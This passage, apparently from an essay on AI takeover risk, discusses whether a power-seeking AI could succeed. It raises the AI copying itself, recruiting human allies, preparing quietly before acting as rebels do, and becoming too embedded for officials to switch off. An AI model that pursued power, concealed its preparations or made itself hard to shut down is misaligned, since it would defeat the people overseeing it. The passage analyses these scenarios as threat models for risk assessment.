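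The result depends heavily on those assumptions. An AI that could copy itself exactly, or grow stronger without creating a new system, would face less risk. People might also build a power-seeking AI themselves. Gans also rules out alliances, but allies supplied 98% of Cortés's army. An AI that could recruit allies would not have to beat every group in order of strength.

People might notice too late that an AI was gaining power. Karnofsky compares a possible AI revolt to a civil war. Rebels often wait until they can act together, because isolated attacks are bound to fail, so a long period of preparation can look peaceful. Governments can act within days against a firm that needs something they control, as they did against Ant and Anthropic. But the American military kept using Claude after calling Anthropic a security risk, and officials who depended on an AI for much more of their work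 might find it even harder to switch off.
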